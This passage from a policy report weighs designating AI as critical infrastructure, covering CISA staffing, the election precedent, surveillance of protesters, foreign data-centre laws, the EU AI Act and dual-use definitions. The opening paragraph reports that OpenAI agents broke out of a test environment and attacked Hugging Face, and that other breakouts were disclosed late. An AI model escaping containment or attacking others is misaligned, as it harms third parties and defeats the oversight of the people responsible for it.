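CIRCIA fits poorly when a developer's own AI system attacks someone else. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The act requires the company that experiences an incident to report it, which here most clearly means Hugging Face. It is less clear whether OpenAI would also have had to report. CNA reported that AI firms disclosed several other breakouts only weeks or months later. The task force is working on national standards for reporting such safety incidents,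 which would address the problem more directly than designation.

### What happened when election systems received the label

On 6 January 2017 Jeh Johnson, then secretary of homeland security, made election infrastructure a subsector of the government facilities sector, a designation that many election officials did not want. It covered voter registration databases, voting machines, polling places and the sites where officials count votes. Johnson acted after Russian interference in the 2016 election, in the last weeks of the Obama administration. The 2013 directive let him approve the change himself, whereas under NSM-22 the secretary makes a recommendation to the president.

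When the Department of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, state officials feared that the federal government would use the label to take control of elections, which states and counties run. The National Association of Secretaries of State passed a resolution opposing the designation that February. Jeh Johnson, the secretary who made the designation, had promised that it would not mean federal takeover, regulation or oversight, and it gave his department no power to set rules for how states run elections.

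States mostly received help. They got a council on which state and local officials held most of the seats, and a centre for sharing information about attacks. The department also offered free scans of election systems and security clearances for senior officials. Congress added 380 million dollars in election security grants in 2018, but that money came from an appropriations law, not the designation.

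In 2025, CISA stopped funding outside election security programmes and largely halted its support for state and local officials, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, which cites Axios. These cuts did not require revoking the designation. Voting machines were still classed as critical infrastructure, but a county that had relied on a free service had to pay for a replacement or do without.

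The election precedent suggests that developers have little reason to fear control through designation alone, or to rely on the services that come with it. Losing those services would hurt a frontier developer less than it hurt a small county, but utilities and hospitals that depend on AI might be hurt as much as the county was. The Constitution gives states a special role in running elections, so Congress can regulate a developer more easily than a state election office. Congress might therefore still impose requirements on AI companies later, even though the 2017 designation had mild effects.

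### Whether CISA could deliver

CISA lost roughly 1,000 people in the first months of Trump's second term, nearly a third of its workforce. Almost all of its senior officials left. The administration's 2026 budget request would have made the reduction permanent by cutting the agency from 3,732 positions to 2,649.

The White House has since changed course. In November 2026 it announced that CISA had filled more than 200 essential positions, expected to hire over 400 more people in the coming months, and no longer had to observe the usual hiring limits. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* reports, citing figures from a congressional hearing on 19 November, that the agency still had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. Hiring another 400 would leave CISA about 600 people short of its January 2025 size, or about 400 short if the hearing figure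 does not yet count the 200 positions already filled. Either way, CISA would take on AI with a smaller staff than it had for the existing sectors in 2024.

Replacing lost experience will take longer than filling the positions. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said in June that hiring about 600 people could take a year. By September, about 250 prospective recruits were waiting for security clearances. AI companies also compete for many of the same engineers and can pay them far more.

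CISA is still deciding which services to keep. Its October strategy sets a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In November, the agency gave staff guidance on major risks and on its own ability to respond, according to *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A president who designated AI as critical infrastructure during the review would be promising developers services that CISA might soon cut.

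CISA's standing in AI policy is also weak. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that public discussion of the task force had left the agency out. Experts told him that without CISA, which regularly deals with many infrastructure operators, the task force could have trouble working with them. Trump's June order does give CISA several AI tasks, but an agency missing from the main policy group would struggle to settle disputes between the group's members.

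Several other bodies already have roles in this area. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs a White House initiative called the Super Intelligence Force. The National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models, and the Treasury and the Pentagon help run Gold Eagle. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* lists the four bodies that Trump's June order told to set up Gold Eagle. Homeland Security is not among them, although CNN's report names it as a partner.

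The White House office that might settle such disputes is changing too. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reported that Clayton was filling in as national cyber director after the removal of Sean Cairncross, while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaited Senate confirmation. The White House also plans to place its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, but has given no completion date, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. Naming one lead agency for AI would help most during this confusion, because developers would at least know whom to call, but this is also when agencies are least likely to agree on which one should lead.

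### Public help with few duties

Critics object that designation would give public resources to rich companies and require little in return. They are right about designation alone. A developer could accept government intelligence and help with incident response, stay out of the council's harder work, and face no penalty for weak security until Congress or an existing regulator acted.

The government could require more of AI developers without a new law by attaching conditions to its contracts. NSM-22 directs agencies to use grants, loans and purchasing to require or encourage better security. A federal contract for a frontier model could require the developer to protect its weights to a set standard and report breakouts promptly. These terms would bind only companies that want the government's business, but most large developers do. CISA could also reserve its free services for operators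 that cannot afford their own.

### Surveillance of protesters

Boguslaw (2026) makes a more serious objection in the American Prospect article *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*. He reports that AI industry groups have spent months seeking a designation that would let companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about US citizens. His sources say the designation's main effect would be more surveillance of people who criticise AI. He presents the report from Americans for Responsible Innovation as part of this campaign.

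He does not name his sources for the claim about motive, and the group's recommendations do not mention protesters. The group wants intelligence on threats to the sector, stronger security standards and research money. Designation could still have effects the group did not ask for. NSM-22 puts the FBI in charge of counterterrorism for critical infrastructure and directs it to find out what information owners and operators need. A designated company would have a regular channel for passing names to the government and receiving reports about people near its buildings.

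Police and intelligence agencies are already watching opponents of AI. WIRED obtained over a thousand pages of internal reports by the FBI, Homeland Security and fusion centres, which pass intelligence between federal agencies and local police. The reports describe a new category of "anti-technology extremists", according to IBTimes UK's *Secret Docs Reveal Trump Admin Zeroes in on Data Centers*. Attack of the Fanboy's *US law enforcement has one domestic target in sight*, which also summarises the documents, says that one fusion centre in Virginia treated photography and observation as suspicious, and that fusion centres often describe data centres as critical infrastructure. In September the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals, even at public demonstrations, may have to notify the government. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign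 Agents”*, reads this as aimed at opponents of data centres, though the warning does not name any specific protests.

Supporters can fairly reply that surveillance began without designation and that some threats are real, since the WIRED reports followed attacks on company executives. But when officials already confuse protest with danger, a designation would make the monitoring easier to justify and give companies a larger part in it. NSM-22 requires agencies to follow laws protecting privacy and civil liberties, which is too general to stop a guard from reporting someone with a camera. A designation could limit information sharing to technical evidence of attacks and specific threats of violence, and forbid companies and agencies from exchanging lists of demonstrators.

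### Trespass laws and faster permits

Protesters could also face heavier sentences under state law. In 2017, after the protests against the Dakota Access pipeline, Oklahoma raised the penalties for trespassing at critical infrastructure. Someone who enters a site intending to damage it can go to prison for a year, and someone who damages it can get up to ten years. An organisation that conspires with trespassers can be fined ten times as much as they can. More than a dozen other states have passed similar laws.

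A federal designation would not automatically bring AI data centres under these laws. Oklahoma's law, like many of the others, lists the facilities it covers, such as refineries, power stations and pipelines. Unless a state's list already covers data centres, its legislature would have to add them. The federal label would give companies a strong argument for adding them. If a state did so, residents who block a construction entrance could risk far more than an ordinary trespass charge. Congress cannot easily control how states use the term, but the president could say in the memorandum that designation is not meant to increase penalties for peaceful protest.

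People who oppose new data centres also worry that designation would speed up construction. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the lead agency to help expedite building, including through simpler permits. But the federal government is already doing this. *The Soldier’s Servant*, a critical newsletter essay by Cowan, describes how Trump's July 2025 order directs agencies to speed up federal permits for AI data centres and their power lines, and to find federal land for them. Designation would not let the president overrule a county zoning board, where residents often fight these projects. It could still influence the board, because a company could tell board members they were voting on critical infrastructure.

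## Existing rules for data centres and for AI used in essential services

The EU, Australia and Singapore have laws that treat large data centres as essential to the country, and Britain is passing one. Making AI models does not by itself bring a developer under any of these laws. For AI used in essential services, the EU has adopted binding rules that start in December 2027, while the United States relies mostly on voluntary guidance.

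### Data centres in Britain

The UK government designated data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024, the first addition to the category since space and defence in 2015. It set up a team of officials to watch for threats to the industry and promised operators priority help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The designation created no legal duties, so ministers needed Parliament to pass enforceable rules.

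The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025. It would extend 2018 regulations that already cover energy, transport, water, health and cloud computing. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the Bill would cover data centres with an IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own needs. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so the thresholds correspond to roughly 800 and 8,000 chips, far fewer than in the clusters that train frontier models.

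Operators would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours and send fuller details within 72. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them, and the largest ordinary fine would be £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Microsoft worries that a cloud company that runs its own data centres could face duplicate duties, because it could count as both a cloud provider and a data centre operator.

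The Bill was still before Parliament on 19 October 2026, when the government tabled an amendment on AI-related cyber incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help the government learn how such incidents occur, with details to follow in secondary legislation. In August, ministers had also raised a possible ban on essential services buying from risky vendors, according to *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026). The data centre duties do not appear to have taken effect by early December.

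### Data centres in the EU, Australia and Singapore

The EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services is the NIS2 directive of 2022. It covers commercial data centre and cloud providers with at least 50 staff, or with turnover and assets both above €10 million. They must manage risks to their systems, including physical ones such as fire and power cuts, and report significant incidents in stages. A faulty software update can count as an incident, even without an attacker. Member states must write the directive into national law, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them for not fully doing so.

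A companion law, the Critical Entities Resilience directive, deals with threats such as sabotage and natural disasters. Member states had until July 2026 to identify the organisations it covers. They can name a data centre or cloud company, but most of the directive's duties do not apply to digital infrastructure, because NIS2 already deals with the same matters. However, any company they name, even a small one, is placed in the stricter tier of NIS2.

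Australia decides which data centres are critical based on their customers. Its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, which Parliament widened in 2021, covers facilities that commercial providers use mainly to store or process data for governments, or business-critical data for operators of other critical assets. This test reflects the consequences of a failure better than a size threshold does. A 5-megawatt site that holds a hospital network's records can matter more than a 50-megawatt site that trains models and serves nobody yet. But regulators need operators to disclose their customers, whereas they can measure megawatts from outside.

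Singapore passed its Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need licences. The law also aims to improve energy efficiency. Some members of parliament worried that it would drive investment to neighbouring countries.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine |
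|---|---|---|---|
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet in effect) | Data centres of 1 MW or more; 10 MW if only for the owner's use | Security measures; incident reports at 24 and 72 hours | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| EU NIS2 directive | Medium and large data centre and cloud providers | Risk management; reports at 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the stricter tier; €7 million or 1.4% for the other |
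| EU Critical Entities Resilience directive | Organisations that member states identify | Risk assessments and resilience plans, mostly not for digital infrastructure | Each member state decides |
| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Commercial facilities that mainly serve governments or other critical operators | Registration; risk programme; incident reports at 12 or 72 hours | 200 penalty units for lacking a risk programme, up to five times that for a company |
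| Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill | Data centres of 10 MW or more, or with S$100 million in average annual local revenue | Licence; physical security; recovery from faults, fires and power cuts | S$1 million or 10% of Singapore turnover |

### Whether these laws reach model developers

A developer can come under these laws because of its buildings or its customers. The Bill would cover a developer's training site above 10 megawatts in Britain even if no outside customer used it. NIS2 would not treat a similar site in the EU as a data centre service, because it excludes facilities that companies run only for themselves. A developer that rents all its computing power would generally fall outside the data centre rules in both places.

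Britain's Bill could also cover AI developers as suppliers. Regulators could designate a "critical supplier" to an essential service if disruption at the supplier could significantly affect the economy or society. Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* describes an incident of the kind ministers have in mind, an attack on the pathology company Synnovis that forced the health service to cancel about 11,000 appointments. If hospitals came to depend on one company's model to read scans, a regulator could make a similar case for designating that company. Later regulations would set these suppliers' duties, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*.

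Some peers want the Bill to deal with models directly. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a "kill switch" amendment that would let the state intervene if a model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government resisted the amendment, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties depend on what a model can do, whether or not anyone relies on it. The EU therefore regulates data centres and models under separate laws, the first mainly to keep services running and the second mainly to prevent harm.

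### The EU's rules for AI inside essential services

The AI Act also covers organisations that use AI. Annex III lists uses that the Act treats as high-risk, and point 2 covers AI "safety components" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A chatbot that answers customers' billing questions for a water company is not high-risk under this point, even though the company is critical.

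The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Its introductory notes give as examples fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres and systems that monitor water pressure. The notes exclude components used only for cybersecurity. A supplier can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

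The heaviest duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that puts the AI system on the market. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must:

- assess and reduce its risks
- check the quality of its training data
- document how it works and write instructions for its users
- make sure it keeps logs and that people can oversee it
- test its accuracy and security.

For infrastructure systems, the provider normally assesses its own compliance without outside approval. This makes the rules cheaper to follow, but regulators may discover bad testing only after a failure.

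The deployer must follow the instructions, put trained people in charge, keep logs for at least six months and stop using the system if it appears dangerous. A deployer that turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties too. The provider and the deployer can each be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Act does not require deployers of infrastructure systems to assess the effects on people's rights, though it does for some other high-risk uses.

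These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. An operator that installs AI before then could therefore run it for years outside the rules. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

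Human oversight may be the hardest duty to carry out well. In an emergency, a power company's control room may face conditions that never appeared in the AI model's training data. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI is poorly suited to such emergencies, in which failures spread from one system to another. They propose four levels of oversight, which operators would choose according to how complex and risky the task is and how bad the consequences could be. The Act likewise ties oversight to a system's risk, but a regulator would still have to decide whether one person watching dozens of automated decisions an hour counts as oversight.

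### Voluntary guidance in the United States

US utilities are adopting AI without comparable rules. T&D World's *Deloitte* summarises an April 2026 survey in which all 60 investor-owned utilities were piloting or deploying traditional AI, such as tools that detect faults. 68 percent were doing the same with generative AI, and 38 percent with agents, which can act with less human direction. The survey counts small trials together with systems in daily use, so it does not show how many utilities would struggle if their AI failed.

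The US government has encouraged critical infrastructure providers to adopt AI. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says the 2025 AI Action Plan directed federal agencies and these providers to integrate AI into their daily work. However, a policy plan cannot compel a private utility to buy AI.

The broadest guidance is a framework that the Department of Homeland Security published in November 2024. It recommends responsibilities for cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, public bodies and civil society. It suggests, for example, that developers test their models for dangerous behaviour and that operators keep people involved in important decisions. The framework covers more of the supply chain than the EU's data centre laws do, but nobody faces a penalty for ignoring it. SC Media's commentary *The government must designate AI as critical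 infrastructure sooner rather than later* argues that designation should build on this framework and NIST's AI risk guidance, and warns against rigid checklists that would soon be out of date.

In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in several countries published more specific guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as pumps and turbines. They advised operators not to let large language models make safety decisions. They also advised operators to send data out from the control network to the AI system, so that the system does not need permanent access to the network, and to keep a way of running the plant without the AI system.

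In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor their control networks. He runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, but his point is sensible. An operator that cannot see activity on its network may be unable to tell whether a strange command came from an attacker, a faulty sensor or its own AI system.

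Federal agencies have also struggled to assess the risk. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 17 assessments of AI risk in critical infrastructure. They covered all 16 sectors and the election subsector.

| What each assessment should contain | Result across the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| An account of its methods | 15 complete, 2 partial |
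| The uses of AI in the sector | 17 complete |
| The potential risks | 16 partial, 1 missing |
| The level of each risk | None complete |
| Ways to reduce the risks | 16 complete |
| Which measure addresses which risk | None complete |

Nearly all the assessments left out how likely each harm was, so the agencies could not calculate the level of risk. They could list an AI camera at a fence and an AI controller on a gas pipeline, but they had no sound way to decide which to address first. The agencies pointed out that they had only 90 days, and GAO also blamed incomplete instructions from the Department of Homeland Security.

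The department agreed to improve its instructions before the next assessments, due in January 2025. But on 20 January, days before the deadline, Donald Trump revoked the executive order that required the assessments. Agencies can still assess AI risks under their general duties to each sector, but they are no longer specifically required to do so every year.

FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, released a framework for their use of AI in November 2026. The OCC already examines these banks and can order them to fix unsafe practices, so they have more reason to follow its framework than a water company has to follow advice.

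### Carnegie's case for acting early

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they are learning to manage its risks. They draw on a year of research and on long experience of bringing digital technology into critical systems. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published their paper, *Load-Bearing*, on 3 December 2026. Kolasky is the former CISA official who spoke to CyberScoop.

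Utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber attacks ever since. The authors think operators are repeating the mistake with AI, with higher stakes. If a bank's AI model fails, a customer may get an unnecessary fraud alert, but if an AI control system fails at a utility, people may lose power or water.

They also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI helps to manage the electricity grid, while the data centres that run AI need electricity, water and communications. A power failure could therefore shut down a tool that engineers need to restore power. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when something goes wrong.

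The authors also worry about concentration. In January 2024 they wrote about daily life's dependence on a handful of cloud companies, and they say several large outages since then have shown the risks they foresaw. Much of the new investment in AI is also going to a few companies.

Their recommendations take established practices for making technology resilient and apply them to AI in critical infrastructure. They address this advice to all branches of the federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations. They stress timing most, because they think the AI boom can bear the cost of safeguards now, whereas operators who wait until AI is deep inside their systems may find changes too difficult or expensive.

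The internet comparison supports acting early, because utilities keep control equipment for decades and cannot easily redesign it. It is less useful for predicting how much harm AI will do. Internet connections harmed utilities mainly by giving attackers a way in. An AI system can also fail by misreading unusual conditions, and we don't know how often that will happen. The comparison between banks and utilities is a little too simple, since a payment system that fails for days could do more damage than a short power cut in one town.

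In an earlier article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky called for measuring the danger directly, and for mapping the systems that AI depends on, strengthening them and testing them under stress.

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, also calls on the government to put more effort into keeping services running. After four discussions with nearly 70 people from industry and government, the coalition made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, including stronger basic cybersecurity and more use of AI to defend industrial equipment. It is therefore asking operators to use more AI while they prepare for AI-assisted attacks.

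Keeping skilled workers is another form of preparation. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) recommends paying for training, recording how experienced staff do their jobs and keeping a reserve of people who regularly take part in drills. It cites the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when states brought retired programmers back to maintain unemployment systems written in COBOL, an old computer language that few younger programmers know. A good reason for public funding is that a company that pays for spare staff, even in years when nobody needs them, has higher costs than a competitor that does not.

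### The outages of November 2026

The November 2026 failures, which some officials reportedly blamed on hurried patches, drew attention to a different risk. Microsoft's email and Teams services went down for hours on 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration halted takeoffs nationwide. *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears* (Phillips, 2026) reports that this affected about a million passengers. The following week JPMorgan Chase and several other large banks had disruptions, and the National Security Agency said some of its networks had temporarily worked poorly.

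The claim that patches caused the outages comes from the *Washington Sun*. *Wall Street and NSA Reveal Tech Outages*, Head Topics' summary of the *Sun*'s report, says three unnamed sources described private conversations in which bank executives and NSA officials gave Congress this explanation. Boguslaw also cited the *Washington Sun* when he wrote that patches had reportedly caused the outages, so his article does not independently confirm the claim.

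The organisations' public explanations differ. The table draws on Phillips, Head Topics and a Russian-language article that presents several of these explanations together, *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026).

| Organisation | Its public explanation | Support for the patching account |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A months-old glitch combined with other factors | Weak, unless a recent patch was one of the other factors |
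| Federal Aviation Administration | A faulty router | Weak; the agency has since paused installing new routers |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software errors | Possible; a bad patch can cause such errors |
| National Security Agency | Planned maintenance | Possible; maintenance often includes patching |

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that nothing so far indicated the outages were related, but he said people should expect "bumps in the road" as companies update old systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared the patches to a vaccine that makes your arm sore for a day.

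There is better evidence that patching has become more hectic. Head Topics' *Bank Regulators Probe JPMorgan Chase Outage as AI-Driven Patching Strains Systems* cites the security firm Qualys, which counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft had addressed that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. A security executive said that companies often install emergency patches within hours, without full testing, in parts of a system that many other programs depend on. The OCC called the JPMorgan outage an isolated incident but plans to check the information it received.

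So hurried patching probably made outages more likely, and it may have caused the trouble at some banks. The evidence does not show that it caused all of these failures, and is weakest for the grounded flights. Mint's opinion column *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* overstates its case when it says AI neither instigated nor enabled any of the recent incidents. Nobody can yet rule out an indirect role for AI, because investigations are unfinished and private accounts point to patches.

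The EU's high-risk rules would do little about this problem. The AI tools were looking for flaws, not running the banks' systems, and the AI Act's introductory notes exclude components that operators use only for cybersecurity. Better testing of patches would help more. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an industry group, recommends careful testing and staged rollouts, in which a company updates a few machines first and watches for trouble. Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* also includes the group's reminder that equipment can fail without AI or an attacker. However, staging leaves machines open to attack while they wait for a patch. Of the 100,000 flaws researchers disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have used 1,363, so companies could install the patches for those flaws first and spend longer testing many of the others.

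Being able to work without a computer system also limits the damage when it fails. On 22 November, Delta Air Lines had a problem in Atlanta with the automated calculation of aircraft weight and balance. Flights were late, but Delta kept sending them out using manual workarounds.

### A water utility adds AI to its pumps

Suppose a water utility with 300 staff serves 150,000 people and buys an AI system to reduce its electricity bill. The system predicts demand and sets the speed of the pumps. Whether the system is high-risk under the EU's AI Act depends on how the utility installs it.

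A water utility's AI system is probably not a safety component if it only suggests pump speeds and an operator checks each one. It clearly is one if the utility also relies on it to detect dangerous pressure and shut off the pumps. The classification is harder when the system sets the speeds itself and a separate switch stops the pumps if pressure gets too high. That switch prevents burst pipes but not low pressure, which can let dirty water seep into the pipes and make people ill. The utility should therefore assume the system is high-risk unless a separate safeguard also protects against low pressure.

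| Stage | In the EU, for a high-risk system installed after 2 December 2027 | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before installation | The supplier must test the system, document it and assess its compliance | The utility can follow the voluntary guidance and write its own terms into the contract |
| Daily operation | The utility must assign trained staff, monitor the system and keep logs | No AI-specific duty; the utility must review risks to its automated systems every five years |
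| After a serious failure | The utility must report under NIS2 and tell the supplier; the supplier may also have to report | The utility must warn customers within 24 hours if there is an immediate risk to health |
| Penalties | Fines under the AI Act and NIS2 | Penalties under existing water law, with none specific to AI |

Suppose a faulty sensor at a water utility reports that pressure is too high. The AI system that controls the pumps slows them, pressure falls for six hours and the utility tells 30,000 people to boil their water. In the EU, the utility would probably have to warn the authorities within 24 hours under NIS2, send more detail within 72 hours and explain the cause within a month. But the AI system's supplier might not have to report anything under the AI Act. The Act counts a disruption of infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is "serious and irreversible", and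 this one ended the same day. If someone became seriously ill, the supplier would have to report it.

The US utility would have to warn its customers, but no federal AI rule would require it to tell anyone that an AI system had caused the problem. CISA's planned incident reporting rule focuses on cyber incidents, so it might not cover a failure caused by a faulty sensor. Other utilities using the same product might therefore learn about the failure only from the supplier or the news.

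A US regulator would also find it hard to add stronger rules without Congress. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water industry groups challenged the policy in court, and the agency withdrew it that October.

The gap matters most for small utilities. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* points out that infrastructure operators include local water authorities with one employee. NIS2 generally leaves out utilities that small, and the US requirement for five-yearly reviews applies only to systems serving more than 3,300 people. But the EU's AI Act would still require suppliers of high-risk systems to test them and write usable instructions. In the United States, that employee would have to judge the supplier's claims alone or pay someone else to.

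## Whether AI is a dual-use technology

AI is dual-use in both senses of the term, because armed forces use it and some models can help people do serious harm. Almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so a case for restricting AI has to rest on what particular systems can do. The evidence for restriction is strongest for models that can break into computer networks, less certain for those that might help cause biological harm, and weak for most other AI.

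The argument for restriction rests on three premises: AI has military uses, some models give material help with serious harm, and nobody can remove the harmful ability without also removing a useful one. Proponents conclude that governments should control AI at its source, before it reaches users, but someone can accept all three premises and still reject that conclusion.

### Three legal definitions

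The EU's export law, Regulation 2021/821, covers items, including software and technology, "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force* notes that this includes anything usable to design or make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A general AI model easily meets this definition.

An item can meet the definition of dual-use without its exporter needing permission. The EU regulation lists the items that need authorisation in an annex. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* says the annex's categories include electronics, computers, lasers and navigation, but not AI. An exporter of an unlisted item still needs authorisation if the item is intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Member states can add their own requirements for reasons of public security.

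The regulation also restricts exports of surveillance technology that a buyer may use for repression. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) explains that the restriction covers items "specially designed" for covert surveillance of individuals through their data. The European Commission had wanted to specify the controlled items, but the final text left exporters to judge which items qualify. A program built to search private messages for dissidents would probably qualify, but a general model that can do the same job probably would not, because it wasn't specially designed for that purpose.

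US export regulations define a dual-use item as one that can be used both for civil purposes and for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Because it includes terrorism, this definition covers some of the misuse that concerns research policymakers. The regulations also cover purely civilian items and some purely military items that the stricter arms regulations leave out, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*. The Commerce Department therefore does not have to show that an AI product is dual-use before controlling it.

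Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 took a different approach and defined a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by what it could do. The text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required all of the following:

- training on broad data, generally without people labelling it
- at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
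- usefulness across a wide range of contexts
- high performance, or the potential for it after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically to support powerful cyber attacks; and evading human control through deception. Only the second is an obvious military use. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse, sensibly, because someone with the model's weights may be able to remove those safeguards.

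The list of interests at risk in Biden's order comes almost word for word from the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, though the order was about the misuse of AI, not the loss of it.

### The reporting thresholds

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the government their training plans, their protections for model weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. It did not require them to ask for permission.

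Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about 12 days and the biological one in about 17 minutes.

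The reporting rule could cover models that fell outside the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". A specialised model that designs proteins, for example, might have too few parameters and too narrow a purpose to meet the definition but still exceed the biological threshold, and the rule covered "any model" that did.

Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His June 2026 order uses a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", which is defined only by hacking ability. A model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless says the 2026 order treats advanced AI as a potential dual-use tool, much like the sensors and lasers that countries already control together.

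The table applies the three definitions to the same four systems. Under the export laws, "dual-use" means only that the system fits the definition.

| System | EU regulation | US export regulations | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chip | Dual-use | Dual-use | Not a model, but a large enough cluster had to be reported |
| General frontier model | Dual-use | Dual-use | Covered if large enough and capable of the dangerous tasks |
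| Biological design model | Dual-use if it could help make a weapon | Dual-use if it could help make a weapon | Probably outside the definition; reportable above 10^23 operations |
| System built only to select military targets | Military, not dual-use | Military; arms or export rules may apply | Covered only if the model inside it qualified |

The export definitions cover almost any capable model, so officials cannot use them to decide which models deserve attention. They could use Biden's definition for that, but only if someone had tested the model for the dangerous skills.

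### Military use in 2026

The US armed forces now use AI in combat operations. The best-documented system is Palantir's Maven, now a Pentagon program of record. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that US forces used AI tools on classified data for real-time targeting in the war with Iran. It cites a March *Washington Post* article whose headline called Anthropic's Claude "central" to the campaign. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that the Pentagon had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

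Maven's status is official, but the accounts of Claude's role come from journalists, and the details of the Venezuelan operation remain classified. "Targeting" could mean that a model summarised intelligence for an analyst or that it proposed what to bomb. The second role carries far more responsibility, and the public evidence does not show which is closer to the truth.

US policy is to expand military use of AI quickly. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

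AI has military uses, and the same commercial product can serve an army and an accounting firm. Military usefulness is a weak reason to restrict AI, because a government that finds a technology useful in war usually wants more of it for its own forces. It does give a government a reason to keep the best systems from a rival, if those systems would add much to what the rival already has.

### Evidence on hacking

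AI models can now carry out serious cyber attacks with little human help. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the company's own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

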